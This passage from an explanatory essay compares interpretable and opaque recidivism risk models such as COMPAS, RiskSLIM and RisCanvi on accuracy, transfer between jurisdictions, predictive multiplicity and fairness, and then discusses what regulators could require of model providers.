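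| COMPAS | the score only | 0.631 | no data |

Wang and colleagues count the logistic regression as opaque because it may have too many terms to follow. The Broward results varied by about 0.02 between test groups, so the small differences among the best models mean little. In the more precise Kentucky results, the boosted trees beat the explainable boosting machine by only 0.008.

The researchers conclude that using interpretable models doesn't reduce accuracy in practice. The table supports this for the explainable boosting machine but not for RiskSLIM, which scored 0.051 below the boosted trees in Kentucky and slightly below COMPAS in Broward. An expert can inspect every graph in an explainable boosting machine, but a defendant would struggle to add up the result by hand. The interpretable models that are easiest to read can therefore be less accurate.

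### Moving a model to another place

RiskSLIM's points tables are short enough to give in full. In Broward, a person gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. In Kentucky, a person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and another for at least five. Both tables convert points into a probability with the same formula:

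P(reoffends) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points))

A score of zero points means a 12% risk, one point 27%, two points 50% and three points 73%. The 23-year-old with one prior arrest has a 12% risk under the Kentucky table. The same person has a 27% risk under the Broward table, or 50% if there was a charge in the last three years.

Part of this difference comes from the outcome each table predicts. The Broward data count any new charge, while the Kentucky data count only charges that led to a conviction. The populations also differ. Reoffending was most common among people aged about 18 to 29 in Broward and among people in their early to mid-thirties in Kentucky.

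Wang and colleagues trained models on data from Kentucky or Broward and tested them on data from the other place. For predictions of any new crime within two years, the AUC of the opaque models fell by 0.035 to 0.060 from Kentucky to Broward and by 0.051 to 0.086 in the other direction. Interpretable models transferred no better, and their AUC fell by 0.046 to 0.120 from Broward to Kentucky. But a reader can see why an interpretable model might fail in a new place, for instance because the Kentucky points table ignores age.

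Training on local data also mattered more than using an opaque model. The Public Safety Assessment's developers built it on cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In Kentucky, the locally trained explainable boosting machine beat it by 0.040, five times the gap between the explainable boosting machine and the boosted trees.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. The researchers labelled about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data, and tested models on people released in 2019. The models predicted whether a person would return to prison for a new crime within five years. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders classified correctly and the share of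 other people classified correctly.

A points-based model scored 70.0%, compared with 55.3% for RisCanvi and 70.7% for CatBoost, an opaque model that an outside audit had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement. RisCanvi is a logistic regression, so opacity does not explain its low score. A high threshold for flagging people may be part of the reason, because RisCanvi missed 84% of reoffenders but wrongly flagged only 5% of other people.

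### Where opaque models predict better

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a small but consistent advantage for opaque models. Across eight classification data sets, on subjects such as spam and wine quality, four types of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. This means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque models ranked about 17 more correctly. The best opaque model for each data set may have had a larger lead than this average.

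They also turned explanations of the opaque models into predictors. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's Shapley values into a curve and added the curves together. The result had an AUC of 0.895, and the same procedure with LIME gave 0.845. The SHAP curves kept about 95% of the opaque models' advantage over guessing, compared with 96% for the additive model.

The explanations mainly lost the combined effects of features, such as youth and a prior arrest in the invented classifier. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining an opaque model with a separate curve for each feature loses the same information as using an additive model from the start. The opaque model can still use that information to predict, which supports a provider who claims higher accuracy. It also supports Rudin's complaint that the explanation leaves out what makes the model better.

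Interpretable models can lose much more performance on other tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with other models on seven data sets, using the F1 score averaged over the classes. On one data set, boosted trees scored 0.942, the new network 0.878 and logistic regression 0.476. On another, the new network scored 0.752 and boosted trees 0.750. A developer who tried only logistic regression on the first data set would greatly overestimate the performance lost by using an interpretable model.

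There is no reliable way to know in advance which interpretable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set did not predict which method would perform best on it. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity adds.

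Comparing models on fixed data may understate the value of being able to read them. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

### Many equally good models

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, and if this group, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this argument as a theory, and *XNNTab* shows that a simple model can fall far short on accuracy.

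The same abundance makes individual ratings harder to justify. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) give an example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each person. Each of the four possible combinations of facts applies to 25 people, and the outcome happens when exactly one fact is true.

| Facts that are true | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
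|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | no | no | yes |
| only the second | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| only the first | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| both | no | yes | no | no | no |

All four models are simple linear classifiers, and each classifies 75 people correctly. Yet any two give different predictions for 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model the developer picks.

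Marx and colleagues define two measures of this problem, both relative to the most accurate model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that a switch to one other good model could change. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one good model would change. If R is the best model's error rate and the others may be worse by at most ε, then

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Reoffending is hard to predict, so the error rate R is large and this limit allows frequent disagreement.

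The choice of model is still arbitrary when the model is interpretable, because models with nearly the same accuracy can give many people different predictions. On the COMPAS records, switching from the best linear model to one that was 1% less accurate changed more than 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one linear model within that tolerance (the ambiguity). For rule lists, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) reports a discrepancy of 11% and an ambiguity of 29% at the same tolerance.

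Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. Two models drawn at random from their set of 78 agreed about a prisoner 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of prisoners got the same result from all 78. Other good models outside the set might have given some of those prisoners a different result. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the threshold. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that such disagreements fall disproportionately on minority groups.

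Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a typical single points-based model, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, so we cannot tell from the statistics whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

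An agency can also choose among models of nearly equal accuracy based on other criteria. Singh and Castillo looked for models with small differences in error rates between groups, and required that a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation never raise the score. If the model is interpretable, outsiders can check the second requirement by reading the weights.

### Readable models can be secret or unjust

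An interpretable model does not help people who are not allowed to see it. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if the company published it. The same is true of RisCanvi's logistic regression. Singh and Castillo observe that prisoners and prison staff typically cannot see the scoring rules of such tools.

Publishing a rule does not make it fair either. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no record. Anyone can see this and object to it, but the list still treats him as a future offender because of his age and sex.

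Wang and colleagues found that their interpretable models met two statistical tests of fairness reasonably well for black and white defendants in Kentucky. They also cite critics who want to abolish risk assessment because every such model relies on racially biased records of arrests. The researchers answer that judges use criminal history too, and that human intuition is less reliable than statistical models. This is an argument for using statistical models in general, and critics can reject it even when the model is interpretable.

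A readable model does not guarantee better decisions either. Liu, Lai and Tan found no significant gain in accuracy when people could see a linear model's weights. Readability is more clearly useful to a lawyer checking a calculation, or to a judge who needs to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

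### What to require of providers

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger rule needs a definition of "equally well". If it meant within 0.01 in AUC, the rule would exclude the boosted trees in Kentucky because the explainable boosting machine comes that close, although the points table does not. Regulators would also have to decide which of those two models is interpretable enough. The weaker rule needs no margin and would still show the public what it gains in return for the opacity. However, a provider could make its own model look better by putting little effort into the alternative, so an outside party should be able to repeat the comparison.

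Companies have little reason to develop models that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that public bodies could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it. Some providers argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score, but Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, the way to improve a score is to improve what it measures. The providers' argument is also weak for the CORELS list, because defendants cannot change their age or past offences.

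A better model for future cases would not explain the ratings people have already received. A prisoner who was denied parole partly because of an opaque score still needs to know whether a mistake affected that score, even if the parole board adopts a points table the next day. Agencies also need the old system's recorded scores and the outcomes for the people it rated to find out whether the replacement is better.
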